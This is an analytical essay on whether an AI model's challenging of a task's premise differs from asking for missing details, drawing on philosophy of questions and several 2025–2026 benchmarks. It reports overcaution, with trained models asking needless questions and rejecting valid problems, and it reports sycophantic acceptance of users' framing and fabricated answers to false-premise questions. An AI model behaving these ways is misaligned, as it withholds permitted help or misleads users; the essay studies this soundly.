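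If questioning the frame differs in kind from asking within it, a model could become very good at asking for missing details without getting better at noticing that it has the wrong task. If the two differ only in degree, the same calculation and perhaps the same training could work for both.

### What a question takes for granted

The logic of questions gives an exact account of one part of the frame, the presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen, revised 2026) reports Belnap and Steel's (1976) definition, on which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Someone who replies that it did not take place gives a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer.

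A question that lists options also presupposes that one of them is correct. The entry's example is "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Read as a choice among three countries, it presupposes that Jones lives in one of them. If the assistant asks "Should the report cover March or April?", a manager who wants February has to correct the question instead of answering it. But a manager who doesn't need a report can answer "Do you need a report?" directly, with "no".

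But a frame includes more than presuppositions. "Which date should the report cover?" can have a true answer even if the report would be no use to the manager. Likewise, an employee can truthfully say how long a meeting will last even if the usual room is too small for it. An assistant that checked the presuppositions of its questions could discover that the meeting had been cancelled, but not that the room was too small.

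With a conditional question, an assistant can ask for a detail without taking the task for granted. The encyclopedia discusses the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply that Ann isn't coming dispels the issue without settling whether Bill will come. An assistant could similarly ask "If you need a full report, which date should it cover?" The manager can then give a date or say that a full report isn't necessary.

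### Carnap, Quine and Schön

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished between questions inside and outside a framework, meaning a system of terms and rules for talking about some kind of thing. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he calls "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" an internal question. People who already talk about physical things can answer it by looking. The question of whether the world of physical things is real is external. Carnap held that no evidence can settle it, because it is really a practical decision about whether to adopt that way of speaking. Efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity can bear on that decision.

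The manager's request has a similar structure. Once both sides accept that the task is a report, the question about the date has a right answer, while whether to write a report at all depends on how useful it would be. The parallel is loose because evidence can show that a report won't help the manager, whereas Carnap thought external questions have no true or false answer.

Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, objected that the line between questioning a frame and asking within it depends partly on notation. If a language has symbols that stand only for numbers, "Are there numbers?" is about a whole category. If the same symbols can also stand for other things, the question is whether some of those things are numbers, which resembles "Are there prime numbers above a hundred?" Quine's deeper objection was to the distinction between statements true by meaning and statements true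 by fact. Without that distinction, he argued, questions about what exists and ordinary scientific questions differ "only in degree and not in kind".

Quine's point about notation also applies to an assistant that fills in a form. If the form has a field for the date but none for the type of document, the question "Is a report what you need?" falls outside the form. If a designer adds a field with the options "report", "chart" and "single figure", the same question becomes a request for an ordinary missing value.

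Philosophers still disagree about Carnap's distinction. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave the distinction's central points untouched. *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics* argues that the issue is more open than Quine allowed. Designers of assistants don't need to settle that dispute, because a question about the frame becomes an ordinary question within it only after someone has thought of the extra field.

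Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, distinguished solving a problem from setting it, which means deciding what the problem is. For example, a traveler sets a problem by deciding that price is what matters, then solves it by finding the cheapest room. A review of his book, *The Reflective Practitioner (Part II)*, describes problem setting as a repeated process in which practitioners frame a situation, work out what follows, and frame it again if they don't like the consequences. On this account, a single question at the start of a task may come too early, because no one has yet seen what the frame leads to.

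### The case for a difference in kind

A clarifying question helps an assistant choose among readings it has already listed. A question about the frame can change three other things:

- the list, as when the manager turns out to want a chart
- the goal, as when the manager wants to decide whom to promote and sales are a poor guide
- the test of success, as when a rough answer by noon is better than a complete one tomorrow.

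Probability theory shows why adding to the list differs from choosing within it. An assistant that learns an answer *y* should update its probability for each reading *r* by Bayes' rule:

P(r | y) = P(y | r) · P(r) / P(y)

If a reading's prior probability, P(r), is zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however well the answer fits that reading. An assistant that has considered only March and April gives February no probability, so choosing between those two months can't lead it to February. If the manager says "February" anyway, the formula divides by zero, because the assistant gave that answer a probability of zero. The formula then gives no result, and the assistant has to make a new list of readings.

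Ask-when-Needed, the prompting method from Wang and colleagues, mostly produces questions within the frame because the model checks each instruction against the values a tool requires. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a place, the model asks for a location because the weather tool needs one. Nothing in the tool's documentation would prompt the model to ask why the user wants the forecast.

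Requests that the tools can't carry out come closest to a problem with the task itself, but the model responds to them only by saying it can't help, without asking what else would serve the user. The instruction to ask about apparent errors gives the model some room to challenge an assumption, but the test's simulated user would treat an unexpected question about the goal as irrelevant.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a different trigger for asking, which has a similar limit. Its model is trained to ask a follow-up question when a tool call fails because information is missing, but a call that serves the wrong goal may not fail. The booking system will accept a six-seat room for fourteen people, so the assistant gets no error message to ask about.

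### The case for a difference of degree

The argument from zero probabilities applies only if the assistant treats its list as complete. The assistant can avoid the problem by adding "none of these" to the list and giving that option a nonzero probability.

A made-up example shows how this works. As in the shopping game, a right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The assistant can ask the user to choose from its list, at a cost of 0.1. If the right reading is on the list, the answer settles the matter and the assistant earns 0.9. With probability *e*, the right reading is not on the list. The user then picks the closest option, the assistant does the wrong thing, and it earns −1.1. The expected reward is:

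(1 − e) × 0.9 + e × (−1.1) = 0.9 − 2e

The assistant could instead ask an open question, such as "What do you need this for?" Suppose this always resolves the matter but lowers the score by 0.2 because it takes longer to answer. The open question then scores 0.8, which is better than the list when *e* is above 0.05.

As a compromise, the assistant can offer the list with "none of these" and ask the open question only if the user chooses that option. If users always choose it when it applies, the assistant earns 0.9 with probability 1 − *e* and 0.7 with probability *e*, for an average of 0.9 − 0.2*e*.

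| Chance that the right reading is off the list | List only | Open question | List with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.896 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 60% | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The extra option beats the plain list whenever there is any chance that the list is incomplete, and it beats the open question until *e* reaches 50%. A question about the frame can then be judged like any other question, by weighing its expected benefit against its drawbacks, without a special theory.

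Higher stakes favour the open question over the plain list. If a wrong action loses *L* instead of 1, the list earns 0.9 − (1 + L)*e*, and the open question is better when *e* is above 0.1/(1 + L). For a loss of 9, the threshold is 1%.

The compromise depends on users recognising when no option fits. If they choose "none of these" only half the time when it applies, the average reward falls to 0.9 − 1.1*e*, and the open question is better once *e* is above about 9%. A user who shares the assistant's mistaken assumption may readily pick a listed option. The open question could fail for the same reason, so assuming that it always resolves the matter may overstate its value.

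### Who supplies the probability

The calculation treats the two kinds of question alike once the assistant has a value for *e*, but it doesn't show where that value comes from. The assistant can compare March with April by looking at the request, but this doesn't work for a reading it hasn't thought of.

Economists have shown that a reasoner can at least have consistent beliefs about outcomes it has not foreseen. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome *x*, meaning "none of the above", to the standard theory of choice. In their example, a patient can take either of two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. Adding *x* to success and failure raises the number of combined outcomes for the two medicines from four to nine. The theory assigns probabilities to the five new combinations and a utility to *x*, which is lower for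 someone who fears the unknown than for someone who finds it exciting.

However, Karni and Vierø infer these probabilities from a person's choices. Their theory doesn't prescribe the probabilities, so a designer can't use it to choose a value for *e*. It also allows a discovery to increase or decrease a person's sense of ignorance. Finding an unknown region of the Earth left fewer to find, while discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions. When an assistant learns that a manager wanted a chart, its list may be nearly complete, or the assistant may have misunderstood what the manager's job involves.

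A developer could estimate *e* from past use. If users chose "none of these" in 60 of 1,000 list questions, the average would be at least 6%, since some users probably picked a listed option by mistake. But an assistant that applied 6% to every request would be calibrated on average but insensitive to differences between requests. If it could choose only between the plain list and the open question, it would ask the open question every time, even for routine requests where its list was almost certainly complete. It needs a sign that a request is unusual, such as fourteen acceptances for a meeting that normally has five people.

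Knowing that something may be missing is also different from knowing what it is. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* argues that people can identify current unknown unknowns only in someone else. I can say that a colleague has overlooked February, but once I notice that I have overlooked it too, it is no longer unknown to me. An assistant can therefore have a reasonable value for *e* and still need another person or source to supply the missing reading.

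### The regress argument

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes a stronger claim, that no reasoner can audit its own frame from within. (Fauriat discloses that the language model Claude generated the paper's prose, though the argument continues Fauriat's earlier work.) The argument has three steps:

1. Every inference uses a finite set of variables and categories that someone chose beforehand.
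2. Whatever they left out does not make the result look more uncertain, because it does not appear in the result at all.
3. A procedure for checking the choice also works from a finite list of things to check, so the same problem arises one level up, and adding further levels never removes it.

Fauriat illustrates the second step with a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. Each feeding makes the turkey more confident that it will be fed again, so its confidence is highest just before the holiday on which the farmer kills it. Its statistics are sound, but they don't include holidays as a category. Formal logic has the same problem, since a proof guarantees its conclusion only if the axioms fit the situation.

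The argument shows that no reasoner can prove its frame complete, but a reasoner can still find some of the frame's faults. The office assistant has records of both the six seats and the fourteen acceptances, so it can compare them and see that the booking won't serve its purpose. This check will miss other problems, such as a fire drill at the same hour, but it is still worth making. Fauriat's own advice includes a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for reasons, and a team can do this without outsiders. If finding some faults counts as an audit, then the claim that no reasoner can audit its frame is too strong.

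The regress also gives no reason to think models are worse off than people. Fauriat applies it to every reasoner that has to select what is relevant, and says something new can enter a frame when someone else points it out or when the reasoner comes across it while exploring. People depend on both, and an assistant can do the same by asking the user or checking the calendar, so its need for outside correction doesn't set it apart.

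A question asked within a mistaken frame can still prompt someone else to correct the frame. In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo describes a tourist who asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is and learns that the town banned coffee years ago. The question had no true direct answer, but asking it exposed the tourist's mistake. Some philosophers hold that people should inquire into a question only if they know it has a true answer. Falbo thinks this is too strict for people who are still learning, and would rule out an inquiry only when it is rational to be sure that it won't improve their understanding.

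The same could happen when an office assistant asks how long a meeting will last and the employee replies that the organiser has cancelled it. The two kinds of question then differ less in practice, but only if the other person knows the assumption is wrong and can say so. An employee who hasn't heard about the cancellation will reply "an hour". A user who can only press one of three buttons can't correct the assumption, and neither can a simulated user that returns only stored answers. When the user shares the assistant's mistake, checking the calendar may work better than asking the user.

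Schön's approach suggests another reply to the regress, which is to try a frame and judge the results instead of certifying the frame in advance. The review of his book lists five tests that practitioners use: whether they can solve the problem they have set, whether they like the result, whether they have made the situation coherent, whether it fits their values and theories, and whether the inquiry is still moving. This list is also finite, so Fauriat's argument applies to it too, but a practitioner who wants a better frame doesn't need proof that it is the best one.

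This works when a trial takes little effort and is easy to undo, which is also when Fauriat recommends exploring. An assistant can show the manager a one-page draft and learn from the reaction that a chart would be better, but it shouldn't delete files to find out whether the user wanted to keep them.

### When the question is unwelcome

Correcting a false assumption can be pointless. In another of Falbo's cases, a stranger at a dog park asks a man, "What's your dog's name?" The man is only looking after the dog for his roommate, but he gives the name without correcting the stranger. The stranger wants something to call the dog while they play, so explaining who owns it would be pedantic. An assistant can decide whether to question an assumption the same way it decides whether to ask anything else, by considering whether the answer could change what it should do.

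A direct question about an assumption can also make someone less willing to talk. Falbo describes a woman who notices bruises on her best friend's arms and strongly suspects the friend's boyfriend. She asks her friend how long he has been doing this, because asking whether he is abusive would seem confrontational and might keep her friend from confiding in her. She takes a risk by presupposing something she doesn't know, but Falbo argues that she may ask because she has good evidence and her friend's safety is at stake. An assistant usually knows much less about the person it is talking to, so it has less reason to take that risk.

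Questions about goals can be presumptuous even when they are polite. The manager may have promised the report to a director, or may have considered a chart and rejected it. Asking "Is a report what you need?" makes the manager justify a decision that the assistant has no authority over. If the assistant asks this about every task, the manager has to defend each request before any work begins. The assistant has better grounds for asking when it can point to something the manager may not have seen, and when continuing would take a lot of time or money or be hard to reverse.

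The assistant can also present what it has found and leave the decision to the user. For example, it could say, "The usual room seats six, and fourteen people have accepted. Should I book a larger one?" The employee doesn't have to defend the meeting. This is an ordinary question with two options because the assistant has already done the harder work of comparing the room's size with the guest list.

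## Tests of whether models question a faulty premise

If questioning an assumption differs only in degree from asking for a missing detail, a model that gets better at one should also get better at the other. Several experiments offer evidence on this, but they differ widely in how much of a problem's framing they call into question. Some add a false fact to an otherwise sound question. Others slant the wording, let a model question its own diagnosis of a problem, or present a goal that a sensible adviser might challenge.

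### Missing details and false claims

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained and tested models on whether they ask for missing details and question false claims. Their benchmark, AskBench, alters questions from four existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In one set of 400 questions, a language model removed or blurred details the answer depends on. For example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. In the other set of 400, the question keeps all its facts, but the user confidently adds wrong claims, such as that the distance a particle travels has no effect on its chance of surviving.

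The tested model can send up to three messages, and the last must be a final answer. A second model plays the user and grades the conversation. It checks whether the tested model obtained every missing detail, or corrected every false claim, before answering. It also records whether the tested model kept asking questions after it had done so.

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each kind of question. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model did what the column describes.

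| Model | Obtained all missing details | Right answer, details missing | Corrected all false claims | Right answer, false claims | Needless question, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 57% | 75% | 84% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 50% | 60% | 73% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 21% | 33% | 19% | 44% | 1% |
| Trained on missing details | 68% | 62% | 64% | 63% | 21% |
| Trained on false claims | 81% | 62% | 89% | 55% | 46% |

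Training on either task also improved performance on the other. After training only on missing details, the small model corrected all the false claims in 64% of conversations, up from 19%. The copy trained to correct false claims obtained missing details more reliably than the copy trained to obtain them.

Part of what carried over may be a habit of holding back an answer. Both copies learned from the same reward. As the paper defines it, the reward subtracts 2 points for a final answer in any message before the last, even if the answer is right. A model would therefore lose points for correcting the user's mistake and solving the problem in one message, although that is often the most helpful reply. This penalty could explain why the copy trained on false claims asked a needless question in 46% of those conversations. That copy also gave fewer right answers than the other, despite correcting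 more claims.

The habit affected clear requests too. On tasks from another benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the trained copies did so for 63% and 50% of them. All the published scores for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, so the test probably included only eight such requests.

A stricter version of AskBench allows two messages and requires the first to contain no answer. There, each copy beat the other on the kind of question it had trained on. The copy trained on false claims corrected all of them in 78% of cases, against 51% for the copy trained on missing details. On questions with missing details, the second copy led by 50% to 42%. So the training also taught something specific to correcting false claims or asking for missing details.

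One result casts doubt on how well these scores measure questioning. On medical exam questions with nothing missing or false, the untrained model scored 65% and the copy trained on false claims scored 99%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. Learning when to ask is unlikely to teach a small model that much medicine. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the grading may have been too generous, since the judge model that graded the test also supplied the reward in training. If the copies did learn the medicine, they could have corrected more false claims only because they knew more medicine.

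The larger models, which had no such training, were clearly better at correcting false claims than at obtaining missing details. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected all the false claims in 75% of conversations but obtained all the missing details in only 12%. A model can correct a claim while giving its answer, but it has to stop and wait for the user to supply a missing detail. Gemini also answered 57% of the incomplete questions correctly, so many of the missing details can't have been essential.

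### Slanted wording

A question can push a model toward a wrong answer without stating anything false. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cases from law, medicine and finance, and with simulated robot tasks. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer.

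The benchmark slants the question by naming a category ("Is this a consumer question?"), by adding a premise that favours a category, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop, or by doing both. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered tens of thousands of these variants.

When the models chose among four categories, they were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording. They scored 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right category and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. The drop in accuracy came from questions that named a wrong category. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 44% with such a question alone and 47% when a misleading premise was added. Larger models were misled less often. Llama 3.1 scored 34% on these questions with 8 billion parameters and 61% with 70 billion.

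Kim and colleagues conclude that a premise has almost no further effect once the question itself is leading. When the premise was misleading but the question was not leading, average accuracy was 74%, higher than for neutral questions. A misleading premise should not make a question easier. In the paper's yes-or-no example of this type, the question still names the right category, which may have helped. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can resist a misleading premise.

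On yes-or-no questions, the models scored between 52% and 61%. Each question appears in a plain form and a negated one, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", so a model that always said yes would score 50%. No model answered every version of any case correctly, but this is a strict test because a case has about 63 yes-or-no versions on average. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases.

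These scores measure resistance to a suggestion more than willingness to question a frame. A model can truthfully answer "no" to "Is this a consumer question?" without objecting to anything. The experiment also cut off replies after 8 or 16 tokens, which left little room for an objection. Kim and colleagues didn't test closed models or let the models reason before answering.

### A model's own mistaken diagnosis

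Sometimes the faulty assumption comes from the model instead of the user. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that fails at a task for a known reason. For example, the arm might drop an object because its grip is weak, the object is heavy or the surface is slippery. They gave six open, image-capable models eight pictures of each failure and had them choose a cause or "cannot be determined". In a separate test, the models could either act on a diagnosis or ask a person one question.

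The models did no better than always guessing the most common cause. When they asked, their final diagnosis was right 70% to 81% of the time, close to the 80% reliability of the scripted person who answered their questions. But they asked just as often when the stated penalty for a question rose from 1 to 10.

Pathak and Krishna examined how two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, worded their questions. Neither model ever asked an open question about what had gone wrong, even when it had just declined to diagnose the failure. Every question from Cosmos asked the person to confirm a suspected cause, as did nearly all the questions about objects the robot couldn't find. When the robot dropped an object, about 60% of Qwen's questions did this, and the rest tried to rule a cause out. The models asked about the cause they were least sure of in only 14%, 3% or 0% of cases, depending on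 the model and the type of failure.

Pathak and Krishna call it a direct contradiction for a model to say that the cause can't be determined and then ask a question that presupposes a cause. This assumes that the model's refusal expressed doubt. Qwen declined to give a diagnosis for all of the dropped objects when "cannot be determined" was the last option listed, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was the first, so its refusals depended mostly on the order of the options. Cosmos kept declining on dropped objects in whatever order the options appeared, so the contradiction is more convincing for Cosmos.

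Asking about the cause a model rates most likely can be reasonable. If it gives three causes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a yes-or-no question about the first yields 1 bit of information on average, while one about the last yields only 0.72. But an open question is more likely to bring up a cause outside these three.

The experiment couldn't penalise a narrow question, because the scripted person gave the same reply whatever the model asked. The prompt also listed the possible causes, so the model didn't have to think of them itself. Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% when the person described what they saw instead of naming a listed cause.

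### Doubtful goals

Requests for advice are a better test of whether models challenge a user's goal. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far models protect a user's self-image, including whether they accept the user's framing. In one example, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offers strategies for doing so, while a human adviser replies that fear is a valuable friend.

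Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the framing in 90% of their replies on average, while people did so in 60%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but the human rate is still useful because it shows that people usually don't challenge the framing. A model that challenged every request would differ from people by 60 percentage points, twice as much as these models did. The human rate is not a target either, and the researchers do not treat the human answers as correct.

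GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges at least 83% of the time. Its errors, up to 17% of classifications, make it hard to tell exactly how often the models challenged a premise.

Another problem is that ELEPHANT may partly measure politeness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They combined ELEPHANT's measures of framing, validation and indirectness with a measure of positivity. When a language model rewrote critical human comments to sound more open to the poster's view, the combined score rose sharply, although 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. This result is for the combined score, so tone may affect the framing measure less than the others.

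Isley and colleagues then tested for actual deference by describing each conflict once in the poster's own words and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the model assigns the poster the same blame in both versions on average, and a higher score means it is more lenient when the poster tells the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56.

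These results are encouraging about current models, but they cover only judgments about who was at fault in a quarrel. The longboarder isn't asking who was at fault, and a model that judges every quarrel impartially could still help with a goal it should have questioned.

The study also suggests how a model could raise a doubt without giving offence. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its judgment first and then reworded it, the score was 0.48. Readers preferred the receptive version of critical comments, even when they agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

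A model may accept a user's framing more because of what it assumes about the user than because it misses a problem. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models rate these assumptions and graded their replies on a 1-to-5 version of ELEPHANT's measures. The more strongly a model assumed that the user was right, the more readily it accepted the user's framing (correlation 0.47). Steering a model's activations toward the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made it accept the framing slightly less.

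Results from a programming interface may not apply to the chat app that most people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* applied ELEPHANT's measures to both in 2026 and found a difference between them.

### Needs the user never mentioned

An agent can go well beyond a request without doubting the request's goal. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Horizontal proactivity means pursuing an unstated need that the agent can identify from what it already knows, while in vertical proactivity the need becomes apparent only after the agent has found something else.

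In one example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but knows neither the order number nor the email address on the account. One agent asks for them sixteen times and never changes the boots. A better agent takes a horizontal step by looking up the account with the customer's name and ZIP code. It then takes vertical steps, using the account to find the order and the order to find which boots to replace.

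To measure both, Levy and colleagues list the facts that each task requires and record which facts an agent can look for only after finding others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer questions that lead to more of the required facts. On the test with the longest chains of dependent facts, it found 90% of the required facts, compared with 78% for the untrained model after the same number of questions. In simulated shop conversations, the share of completed tasks rose from about 13% to 33%, though there were only 25 tasks.

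Vertical proactivity is scored against a list of facts required by the task as given, so an agent gets no credit for asking whether the customer would be better off returning the boots. Despite its name, the measure doesn't cover deeper questions about the user's purpose. Most of the agent's questions are searches of records, not questions to a person. The results show that a model can learn to find missing information through several steps while accepting the task as given.

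### Nonsense and impossible problems

Some requests are so badly formed that no answer would help. BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports the share of questions on which each model clearly pushed back:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
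| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

These models date from early 2026 or earlier. Their results vary widely, and Arena suggests that training choices explain the variation better than size or reasoning. Longer reasoning did not reliably help and made several model families worse. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of 20 models, similarly found that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%.

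But the three judge models give full marks only to a reply that identifies the nonsense and declines to engage with the question. A reply that points out the problem and then tries to help gets partial credit at most. The judges agreed on about 80% of replies. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on an independent blog, found that scores tended to fall when reasoning made replies longer. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from the judges marking down thorough replies.

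People also disagree about which questions are faulty. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), two annotators checked science questions that might be unsolvable. Both labeled 2,610 of them faulty. Another 13,198 did not get that label from both annotators and went into a "semi-false" set. If a model objects to a question in that set, one annotator might agree with the objection while the other finds it pedantic.

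*Soohak* (2026) reduces the effect of a model's manner on its score. On its ill-posed mathematics questions, it gives credit only if the model explains that the question has no well-defined answer as written, and gives none for a bare refusal. This is a sensible standard for an assistant, since a user can't fix a request without knowing what is wrong with it.

Like NoisyToolBench, BullshitBench contains no sound requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) avoids this flaw by pairing each of 30 mechanics problems with a physically impossible version. Three recent models, given no warning that problems might be flawed, accepted the impossible version as solvable in 12 of 90 cases.

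Yang and Wang later asked four models from one provider to call a problem "flawed" if it was and to explain the defect. Three of them rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Encouraging models to look for faults can therefore make them worse at ordinary work, much as AskBench's training made a model ask needless questions.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model refused to answer only 0.7% of ordinary questions, but it abstained on only 31% of questions with a false premise and made up answers to the rest.

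### One skill or several

Knowing the truth may be enough to correct a false claim. When Cheng, Sieh and colleagues steered models toward different assumptions about the user, the models became hardly any better at challenging false beliefs about cancer. The researchers suggest that steering can't supply medical facts the models lack. But medical knowledge is little help when the user leaves out a detail such as the patient's age, because a model can't work that out from medical facts.

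An experiment could separate knowledge from willingness to object by first asking the model directly whether the claim is true, then counting only the cases where the model knows it is false. The compositionality gap is similarly calculated only from questions where a model knows both facts. AskBench doesn't do this, so its correction scores combine knowledge with willingness to object.

Comparisons between models also suggest that asking for missing information and rejecting nonsense are separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than GPT-5.4 at the first on HiL-Bench, but worse at the second on BullshitBench. If both depended on a single skill, the same model would probably have done better on both tests, though two models on two very different tests are weak evidence.

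Recognising missing information may involve several abilities. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) altered reasoning problems in six ways and found that no model did well on all six. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a qualifying phrase had changed. A single score would hide such differences. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, combines missing, conflicting and unsafe premises into one overall detection rate, although it also sorts its requests by type.

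The transfer in AskBench is the best evidence for a shared skill, but that skill may be only a form of control. Both copies learned to delay their answer and examine the request first, which helps with missing details and false claims alike. The model still has to detect different things in each case, and it needs different knowledge to do so. Wagner's finding that models have separate internal signals for a wrong answer and an unanswerable question also supports this narrower reading.

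The results therefore favour the view that models have several skills that share a readiness to hold back. The evidence is weakest on goals, because none of these studies trained a model to ask for missing details and then tested whether it would question what the user was trying to achieve. An experiment could test this with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the task serves its stated purpose, such as booking a six-seat room for five people or for fourteen. It would count objections to the sound requests as well as the faulty ones.
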